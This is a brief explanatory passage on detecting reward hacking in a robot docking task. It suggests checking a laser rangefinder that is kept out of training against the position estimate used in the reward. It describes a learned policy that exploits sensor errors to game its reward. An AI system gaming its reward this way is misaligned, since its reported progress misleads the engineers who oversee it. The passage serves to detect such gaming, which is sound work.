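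The engineer can reduce this risk by monitoring at least one quantity that isn't used in training. For example, the reward could use the robot's position estimate while the monitor uses a laser rangefinder on the dock. If the position estimate keeps getting closer to the dock but the rangefinder shows no progress, either a sensor is faulty or the policy has learned to exploit errors in the estimate.
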